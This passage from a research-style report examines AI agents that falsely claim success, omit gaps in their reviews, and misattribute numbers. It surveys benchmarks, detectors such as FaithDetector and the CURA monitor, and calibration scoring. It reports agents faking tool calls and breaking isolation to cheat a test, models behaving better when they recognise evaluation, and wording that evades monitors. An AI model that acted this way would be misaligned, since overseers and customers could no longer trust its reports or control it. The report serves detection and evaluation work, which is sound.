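Reading everything is not always sensible. A human expert asked for one page on a billing service's main security risks might read the payment code and only search the rest for known problems. Smyth and colleagues accept that an agent may work this way, so they did not treat an incomplete review as misleading if the agent disclosed the gap. In one run, Claude Opus 5 disclosed its gap well, reporting that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 proofs it had not read.

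In the prompts, users also asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review, which in effect meant saying what they had left out. Even a good reason for not opening a file does not justify claiming to have read it.

The case against omissions is weaker. In the release scenario, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and traced all the registered routes. Both statements were true, but the agent did not mention that it had left 85 of the modules unopened. Some readers would feel misled, while others would notice that it never claimed to have read everything. Omissions also did less damage, as the runs with omissions missed 42.0% of the defects.

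Readers who don't want to count omissions can use the 52.8% figure for explicit false claims instead. Doing so moves Grok-4.6 from fifth place to first. A shop that relies on reports to decide what to check should probably count omissions, because an omission would lead a clerk to skip the check just as a false claim would.

### How far to trust the labels

The 80.4% figure depends on the program's record of which files an agent opened, which requires no judgement, and on Claude Opus 4.8's reading of the reports, which does. Smyth and colleagues had the model judge each incomplete run eight times. It gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report made an explicit claim or only omitted the gap.

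This shows that the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong, for example by always mistaking a vague disclosure for an omission. For the true misleading rate to be as low as 50%, though, about 38% of the judge's verdicts of "misleading" would have to be wrong, which seems unlikely when the agent plainly says in so many of the reports that it read everything. The ranking of models is less certain, particularly because the judge and the best-ranked model both come from Anthropic. It would take little work to have two people check the judge's verdicts by labeling a random hundred of the incomplete runs.

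The transcript also has to be genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Evaluators should record tool calls with software that the agent can't alter.

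### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Reports of research results add another difficulty, because an agent can misreport a number it really measured. A paper might give 91% as the accuracy of one method when the agent had measured it for another. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in papers from a benchmark where nine AI research agents each attempted 15 open problems. The benchmark's LLM judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity.

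The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

A reader who checked reports only by searching the agent's files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around each number with the description of its possible source. People confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it approved (92%). But the program approved only 23% of the claims, and most of the others were sound too, so a missing approval is a reason to check a claim rather than reject it.

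These results come from a small sample of papers on one benchmark. The benchmark's overall pass rate also depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers had a different model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the original judge had.

### What developers publish

Developers have begun to report false claims by their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

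The published rates can be much lower than OverclaimBench's. The company Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 card lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, 40% of all Fable 5 runs ended in a misleading report. The tests use different tasks and criteria, so both figures may be correct. But anyone who took 4.6% as the model's general rate of false reporting would greatly underestimate the rate for long file reviews.

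A newer model may be less honest in some respects. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". The pressure came from instructions to assert things the model knew to be false, so this test did not measure whether it reports its own failures. The November card for Mythos 5.2 covers both impossible tasks and honesty, according to the section-by-section review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

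An outside test gives tentative evidence about Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first thought a grader had wrongly marked honest solutions as cheating, because the model's explanations were convincing. On closer inspection, peralice found that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and that the differences changed what the solutions did. After a couple of days of testing, peralice thought Fable 5.2 overclaimed about as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

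The same test suggests that all published scores could be too favourable, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. On one task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Models may also report more honestly when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

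The prompt may also matter. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends prompts specific to this model for topics that include early stopping and final reports. A shop should test reporting with the same prompt and software it will use for real refunds, and make the test requests look like ordinary ones.

### Possible causes

The best evidence about causes is for the instructions, which Guo and colleagues changed while keeping the models the same. Strict answer formats clearly increased undisclosed failures in all three models. Adding a follow-up analysis task had a smaller effect. When the researchers asked only for the download, undisclosed failures fell by 20 points for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 14 for Kimi K2 and 2.5 for GLM-4.5. Instructions can't be the whole explanation, since many failures remained undisclosed after these changes.

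Training may also reward false claims of success, because a grader that sees only the final report may score a convincing false claim higher than an honest admission of failure. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. They also cite an experiment in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without an equal gain in correctness.

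OpenAI's remedy evidently didn't solve the problem for long reviews, since the three GPT-5.6 models came after it and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Training on broken tools may teach a model to report broken tools without teaching it to report that it stopped reading halfway. But OverclaimBench didn't vary the models' training, so it can't confirm that training caused the false claims.

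Smyth and colleagues suggest another explanation that doesn't require careless grading. If the training tasks were short enough that models always did the work they reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only when tasks became long or tedious. This fits the results, but nobody has tested it against the careless-grading explanation.

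Guo and colleagues also suspect that agents treat tool errors as minor setbacks because an error is just another line of text. The failure-reporting tool's benefit is consistent with this, though the tool may only have reminded agents that they were allowed to report failure. In many transcripts, the agent noted that information was missing, with comments such as "No results found!", before it gave a confident answer.

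A few OverclaimBench runs suggest that agents sometimes describe what they expect to find rather than what is there. In some runs, a model asked to sign off a single flawed proof restated the flawed step in its correct form and certified that every step was justified, even though that step was the only one in the file without a justification. These are isolated examples, and they may explain why agents miss defects better than they explain why agents make false claims about files they never opened.

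The explanations call for different changes to training. If reports are misleading graders, the graders need to see the transcript. If the training tasks were too easy, better graders would make little difference until developers also added tasks long enough that agents might stop early.

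## Detecting false claims of success without an answer key

Every test so far has relied on an answer key, such as the correct final database or, in the study by Smyth and colleagues, a list of files the agent should have opened. Real refund requests don't have one, so a check in ordinary use has to use the agent's report, the transcript or the state the agent leaves behind.

LLM judges are often used to detect false claims of success, but two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how well they work. One found that judges did little better than guessing, and the other found that a recent model caught most false claims.

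### False success in customer service

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026) analysed 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. It counted phrases such as "successfully" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. Human labels matched the program's on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

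| | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

An evaluator who counts the unclear messages as silent failures would get an overall share of 56% instead of 36%.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the result. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but treats it as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, and its tasks differ in other ways. False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Instead of checking whether an action had worked, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue in its written reasoning that it must have.

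Advani found the same behaviour on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. Some AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents recorded "success" 75.8% of the time. These agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are old models, so the percentage is probably a poor guide to current agents.

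### Judges compared with word counts

Advani then tested whether five LLM judges could tell false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from 2024 or 2025. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. None of the five exceeded 0.65 with any of the prompts.

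A much simpler program did better. It counted words and pairs of words in each run and learned from labelled examples which ones were associated with false success. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

The mix of domains made the classifier's task easier, however. Telecom supplied 44% of the successful runs but only 2% of the false successes, so a program that only recognised telecom runs would score about 0.71. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most 0.70. Adding about 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the score back up to 0.83, but those examples can be expensive. If 2.5% of a shop's refunds end in silent failure, finding 100 failures means checking about 4,000 refunds, which would cost $80,000 at $20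 per check.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs for review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. These figures are not comparable because the two methods were tested on runs with different rates of false success, about 7% for the classifier and 45% for the judge, as calculated from the published precision and recall. At a 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of false successes. The AUROC comparison is sounder because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier also scored 0.83 on the judges' test set.

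The AppWorld comparison is less informative because all the runs in it had failed. The best judge scored 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95, but even a perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed its task, would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5. The classifier learned to tell whether an agent had recorded "success" or "fail", information already stated in the record.

### Why the judges did badly

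Advani attributes this to confident wording misleading the judges. They rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, although neither kind of run had completed the task. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of failed runs to confidently report success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 runs.

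Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Also giving it the benchmark's list of expected actions didn't help further (0.63), even though the task was then little more than comparing two lists. The judges may have been poor at such comparisons, in which case newer models could do better. They may also have lacked some of the evidence, since the study cut tool results to 300 characters when it prepared runs for the classifiers, and the judges may have read the same shortened text.

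### False claims in real coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) studied conversations that software developers had with coding agents and chose to make public. It counted a claim as unfaithful if the records of the work contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

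This percentage includes reports on successful runs, so it does not measure the share of silent failures. To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues studied 339 other claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Some fit more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending a change to the wrong repository |
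| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent named a cause for silent audio without ruling out others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check covered an older version |

Most of these reports described real work. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a reader who saw the test results would have had little reason to doubt the report.

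Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures include repairs to the work as well as corrections to the report, and they cover only false claims that somebody noticed.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It lists the checkable claims in a report, compares each one with the transcript up to that point, and gives a verdict with the supporting evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

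| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. A detector that never flagged a claim as unfaithful would have a macro-F1 of about 44%. In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the plain request missed.

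The test covered 2,356 claims that Yang and colleagues had already labelled. Alarms about anything else in a report did not affect a detector's score, so precision could be lower in practice. The researchers also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. The 12.6-point advantage is still large compared with its margin of error of about three points.

### Do the two studies disagree?

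Advani's judges had to decide whether the agent had reached the right end state, whereas FaithDetector checked whether the records supported what the agent wrote. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy, pays a customer $40 that the shop doesn't owe, and reports "I have refunded $40". The records support the report, but the run has failed. To notice the failure, a judge has to work out what the policy required, which may be as hard as doing the task.

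FaithDetector's judge, a model from September 2026, is also about a year newer than the newest of Advani's judges. Given only the plain request, that model still caught 60% of unfaithful claims, so the detailed instructions can't account for all of FaithDetector's success.

Other studies suggest that a judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Advani's best judge, agreed with human labels on 78–87% of phone-agent runs. Most of the judging methods in those tests supplied screenshots. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 and a Claude Opus model reached an AUROC of about 0.92 on web-agent runs when they could read the contents of the final page, but the judges in that study were still poor at spotting unwanted side effects. Neither study was limited to runs where the agent claimed success, so the agents' failures may have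 been easier to recognise than those in Advani's study.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used the same judge throughout, Qwen2.5 14B (a small model from 2024), and varied what it saw and what it had to do. He simulated a refund desk, generated 100 correct runs, and made 300 faulty versions of them with one planted fault each. In 200 of the faulty versions, the fault, such as a skipped eligibility check, did not change the agent's final reply. The table shows how much more often the judge flagged these faulty runs than the correct runs they came from.

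| What the judge saw | What it had to do | Difference in flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 points |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 69 points |
| Every step | Check each step | 100 points |

An old, small model therefore went from useless to perfect on these faults without any change to the model itself. But it missed most of the promises that the agent had made up in its reply, flagging one of four invented sentences every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. Better evidence and instructions may be enough to catch a skipped step, while checking the wording of a report may also require a stronger model.

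No single comparison yet separates these explanations. One that did would need runs in which the agent claimed success and the researchers had a hidden answer key. Experts would label whether each run reached the right end state and whether the records supported each claim. GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra would then judge the same runs on both questions, with and without permission to look up the end state. If the newer model did well on both questions without that permission, the age of the judges would explain most of the gap. If both models did well on the claims but badly on the end state, the difference between the questions would explain it. If looking up the end state closed the gap, the judges' lack of evidence would explain it.

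### An alarm while the agent is still working

A failing run may show signs of trouble long before its final report. *CURA*, from August 2026, is a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer, and it makes no use of a judge. At each step it measures six signals, including how much text the agent is producing, whether it keeps returning to the same screens, and whether its reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles". It combines them into a score *S* that rises when the step looks unlike those of successful runs. It then keeps a running total

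*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. Subtracting 0.5 at each step lets the total fall back towards zero after a brief difficulty, so an alarm usually means that the trouble has lasted. This is a standard technique from industrial inspection, known as CUSUM.

The researchers chose a threshold that, with 95% confidence, keeps the false-alarm rate within a set maximum, such as 10% of successful runs. They tested thresholds on successful runs that they had kept out of the monitor's training, starting with the highest and going lower for as long as a statistical test could rule out a false-alarm rate above the maximum. This method requires no labelled failures, which helps a shop that has seen very few, but it does require runs known to be successful, so the shop must check some refunds first.

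At the 10% setting, the monitor raised an alarm in 42% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and in 6.6% of successful ones. The false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% on successful runs not used to set the threshold. Counting the agent's output tokens alone caught 34% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate. Much of the monitor's benefit therefore comes from detecting when a run produces an unusual amount of text.

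The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any failures. The monitor missed all five failures in word-processing and media-player tasks, where agents tended to finish quickly and confidently. The guarantee also holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. The false-alarm rate tripled when a different model planned the tasks.

Run length can help detect false claims of success even without the monitor. The agent's claims were correct 88% of the time when it made them within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when it made them after more than 50.

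### The agent that never declared failure

The earlier comparison, in which the stronger agent never declared failure and the weaker one did so 142 times, also comes from *CURA*. The contrast is less striking in light of the study's appendix, which shows that the stronger agent's instructions were contradictory. They required it to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible, but also said that an earlier check had already settled whether the task was possible and that it should not second-guess the result. That check wrongly approved seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible but still followed the check's verdict.

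The weaker agent's 142 declarations of failure may not have been voluntary either. Of its 361 runs, 214 ended in a claim of success and the other 147 reached the limit of 100 steps, so the declared failures seem to be runs that ran out of steps. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that better agents are less willing to admit failure. The stronger agent's false claims of success are much better established, and 61 of the 64 mentioned no problem.

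### Checking refunds in practice

For a shop, the evidence supports starting with the most direct check available:

1. **Check the state.** For every refund the agent reports as done, a program looks up the payment and confirms the customer, the order and the amount. In the example of the wrong repository, looking at the pull request (the proposed change) would have shown that the new code was missing.
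2. **Compare the claims with the records.** A recent model lists the factual claims in the report and finds the tool result that supports each one. It should see the full transcript and check that the evidence concerns the right order. Claims that the state check has already confirmed can be left out.
3. **Audit a random sample.** People review some of the refunds, following the same steps as in the audit of a grader.

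The payment lookup needs no answer key because it only checks whether the reported payment exists. A program can also check whether the customer was entitled to the money, but only if the policy is simple enough to write as rules. If a program can't do the lookup, an AI model with access to the systems may be able to. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges of this kind, which gather evidence and run checks before reaching a verdict. Such a judge should have permission to read the shop's records but not to change them.

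Sediqin and colleagues checked agents' claims of success by rerunning each task's grading program on the work the agent had saved. They counted a claim as false only if the rerun confirmed the failure. On 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, they confirmed 17 false claims by Claude Opus 5, 40 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A shop has no grading program for each request, but it can similarly check the result by looking up the payment before it blames either the agent or the monitor.

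The audit is necessary because some errors don't show up in either the payment or the transcript. In one *CURA* task, the agent made wrong assumptions about how to edit a document, then carried out its plan with no visible difficulty. The refund based on a misread policy would also pass the first two checks. The sample has to include refunds that raised no alarm, or the shop won't learn how many failures its monitor misses.

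### When silent failures are rare

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Let *b* be the fraction of reported successes that are false, *d* the fraction of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the fraction of real successes that it flags by mistake. The fraction of alarms that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The earlier agent fails 50 times in 1,000 refunds and discloses half of its failures, so it reports 975 successes, of which 25 are false. The table shows what happens if a monitor catches 80% of the false ones.

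| False-alarm rate | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Silent failures among unflagged refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 190 | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 20 | 48 | 30% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 68% | 0.5% |

The monitor is worth using even though nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. At the earlier prices, checking a group of refunds pays off if more than about 2.2% of them are bad. With a 20% false-alarm rate, the clerk spends $4,200 checking 210 flagged refunds and prevents $18,000 in losses. Checking all 975 would cost $19,500 and prevent $22,500 in losses. Well under 2.2% of the unflagged refunds are bad, so the clerk can skip them apart from the audit.

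The same monitor would be a bad way to cancel refunds automatically, since it would stop 190 correct payments to catch 20 bad ones. It also becomes less useful as the agent improves. If silent failures became ten times rarer, only about 1% of its alarms would be right, and even checking the flagged refunds by hand would cost more than it saved. The monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would still be worth using, because about 4% of its alarms would be right.

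The false-alarm rate is especially important when failures are rare, and a small test doesn't measure it precisely enough. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. He calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its alarms would be right. For the judge that saw only the reply, 9% of alarms would be right.

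A detector that rarely errs on individual claims can also err much more often on whole reports. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful claims, and the reports in its test contained nearly six labelled claims on average. If the errors were independent, about 12% of completely accurate reports of that length would trigger at least one false alarm. A shop can reduce false alarms by checking only the claims that affect customers or money.

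### Training against the detector

A detector that works now may stop working if developers train models to avoid triggering it. Models can change their wording most easily. A classifier that treats "successfully" as a sign of a false report would miss one that used different words, and a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for phrases like "not working" would miss an agent that no longer wrote them. *CURA* recommends never training an agent against its own monitor.

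Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

FaithDetector depends less on particular phrases because it compares each claim with the records. An agent could still avoid being flagged by claiming less. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents for making no false claims would favour reports that leave things out, and they suggest scoring accurate reports above needlessly vague ones. A payment lookup is harder to evade because its result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

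The shop doesn't train the model, but its supplier may train new versions against similar detectors. This is another reason to repeat the audit after each update. Fewer alarms could mean that the agent has become more honest or that its false claims have become harder to detect.

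## Measuring whether stated confidence matches results

Besides having a monitor judge a refund, the shop can ask the agent how likely it is that it processed the refund correctly. If the refunds with low confidence are the ones that fail, the clerk can check only those. To test this, an evaluator records the agent's stated confidence for each run and compares it with the outcome.

### Where the figure comes from

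The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works on almost any task, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the answer depends on the wording of the prompt. If the stated confidence doesn't match the results, the model may have no useful internal signal of its uncertainty, or it may express that signal badly.

Another method uses the probability a language model assigns to each token it writes. For a one-word answer, that probability is a natural measure of confidence, but in longer work, averaging across all the tokens obscures the few that matter. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that the average probability was 0.962 for CodeLlama's correct programs and 0.956 for its incorrect ones. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), token probabilities from a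 small Qwen coding model separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. A method that read the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.84, but a company using a supplier's model usually has no access to those activations.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement like this is a useful warning. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct, though, because the all-or-nothing agent would repeat the same mistake every time. Repeating a whole refund task is also expensive, and the shop would have to run it on a copy of its database to avoid paying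 the customer more than once.

### One answer or the whole task

Suppose a refund takes 20 steps, and the agent is 99% confident in each. If those figures are accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An evaluator should therefore ask the agent how confident it is in the whole refund. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives another reason to do this. A long task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear what would make a single step correct, but the final outcome can be graded.

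The question should also use the grader's definition of success. Otherwise, the agent that refunded $40 the shop didn't owe could correctly state 99% confidence that it had made the payment, even though the grader would count the refund as a failure.

When to estimate confidence depends on the decision the estimate is for. The shop can use an estimate made before the run to decide whether to delegate the request, one made during the run to decide whether to stop it, and one made afterwards to decide whether to check the result.

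### Three scores for one set of forecasts

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and succeeds on 45. It states 60% on the other 40 and succeeds on 20.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from the success rate. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups by confidence, usually ten equal ranges, and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks:

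0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.13.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better:

(45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.23.

*AUROC* measures discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, as in the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). With 65 successes and 35 failures there are 2,275 pairs. The success has the higher figure in 45 × 20 = 900 of them, and 1,075 are ties, so

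AUROC = (900 + 1,075/2) / 2,275 = 0.63.

The table compares this agent with three other forecasters on the same 100 tasks.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Always states 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| The agent, with 90% changed to 75% and 60% to 50% | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |
| States 99% for every success and 98% for every failure | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1 |

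The forecaster who always states 65% is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly better Brier score than the agent, but is useless for choosing which tasks to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about constant forecasts in general. The last forecaster is the worst calibrated but the most useful, because the clerk could find every failure by checking the tasks marked 98%.

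The Brier score combines both qualities. Always forecasting the average success rate would score 0.2275 here. The agent's miscalibration adds 0.0175, and its ability to separate easier tasks from harder ones subtracts 0.015, so its score is 0.23. Correcting the two figures, as in the third row, removes the 0.0175 penalty and keeps the 0.015 reduction.

Chance also affects ECE. If the agent's figures of 90% and 60% were exactly right in the long run, tests of 100 tasks would still give an average ECE of about 0.04. Small differences in ECE between agents therefore mean little in a test of that size.

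### Factual questions and the "hallucination rate"

Models can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which models answer from memory (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones equally and does neither for refusals. Only three leading models scored above zero at launch.

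Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

This rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part, on the questions it did not answer correctly. In December 2026 the lowest rates were 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort). LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next with 8%. A model can therefore have a low rate without wide knowledge, and one that refused every question would score 0%.

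Claude Fable 5.2 had the best main score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions where it gave a wrong answer, was about 57% (12/21), or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. When it did answer, it was right about 87% of the time, which is the more informative figure for a user who acts on every answer.

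The hallucination rate does not use stated confidence, so it does not measure calibration error. A model that answered every question with 79% stated confidence and got 79% right would be perfectly calibrated but have a hallucination rate of 100%. If a model instead answered 79% of the questions, all correctly, with 50% stated confidence and refused the rest, its hallucination rate would be 0%, but its ECE on the questions it answered would be 0.5.

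Developers can reduce the rate without making models less knowledgeable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures predate version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, so they aren't directly comparable with the December figures.

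### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who want high scores on such tests therefore have a reason to train models to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch and says it is finished.

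Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, and 90% gives nine. (For 75% the formula gives three points, although the paper prints two.) AA-Omniscience subtracts one point, so a model does best on its main score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. Even a perfectly calibrated model that followed this rule would get many of its less certain answers wrong.

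Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to base the penalty on real harms, which differ between users. But a shop knows its own costs. If a silent failure costs $1,000 and passing the request to a clerk costs $100, the agent should report a refund as done only if the report is at least 90% likely to be right.

This argument explains why a developer might produce a model that guesses, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing comes from test scores. It also concerns whether a model answers, not how accurate its stated percentages are. Tests that only mark answers right or wrong don't score these percentages, so they give developers no reason to improve them. Kalai and colleagues suggest repeating a test at several confidence thresholds, without asking the model for percentages, and checking whether its rates of right and wrong answers change as they should.

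### Three coding agents that expected to succeed

Agents need a separate test, because an agent can know many facts and still misjudge whether it will finish a job. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, carried out one on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-Bench Pro. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the patches. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it, and it gave its estimate under one of four conditions:

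- before the work, from the task description and the existing code,
- during the work, from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps,
- after the work, from the finished patch, or
- after the work, with instructions to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
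| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average prediction in the table is far above the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of the estimates for successful patches gave a chance below 30%.

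Always forecasting Claude's actual success rate of 27% would have given a Brier score of 0.20, better than the 0.26 scored by the best of Claude's three methods. The other two models did even worse by this comparison.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistake. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether the patch would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

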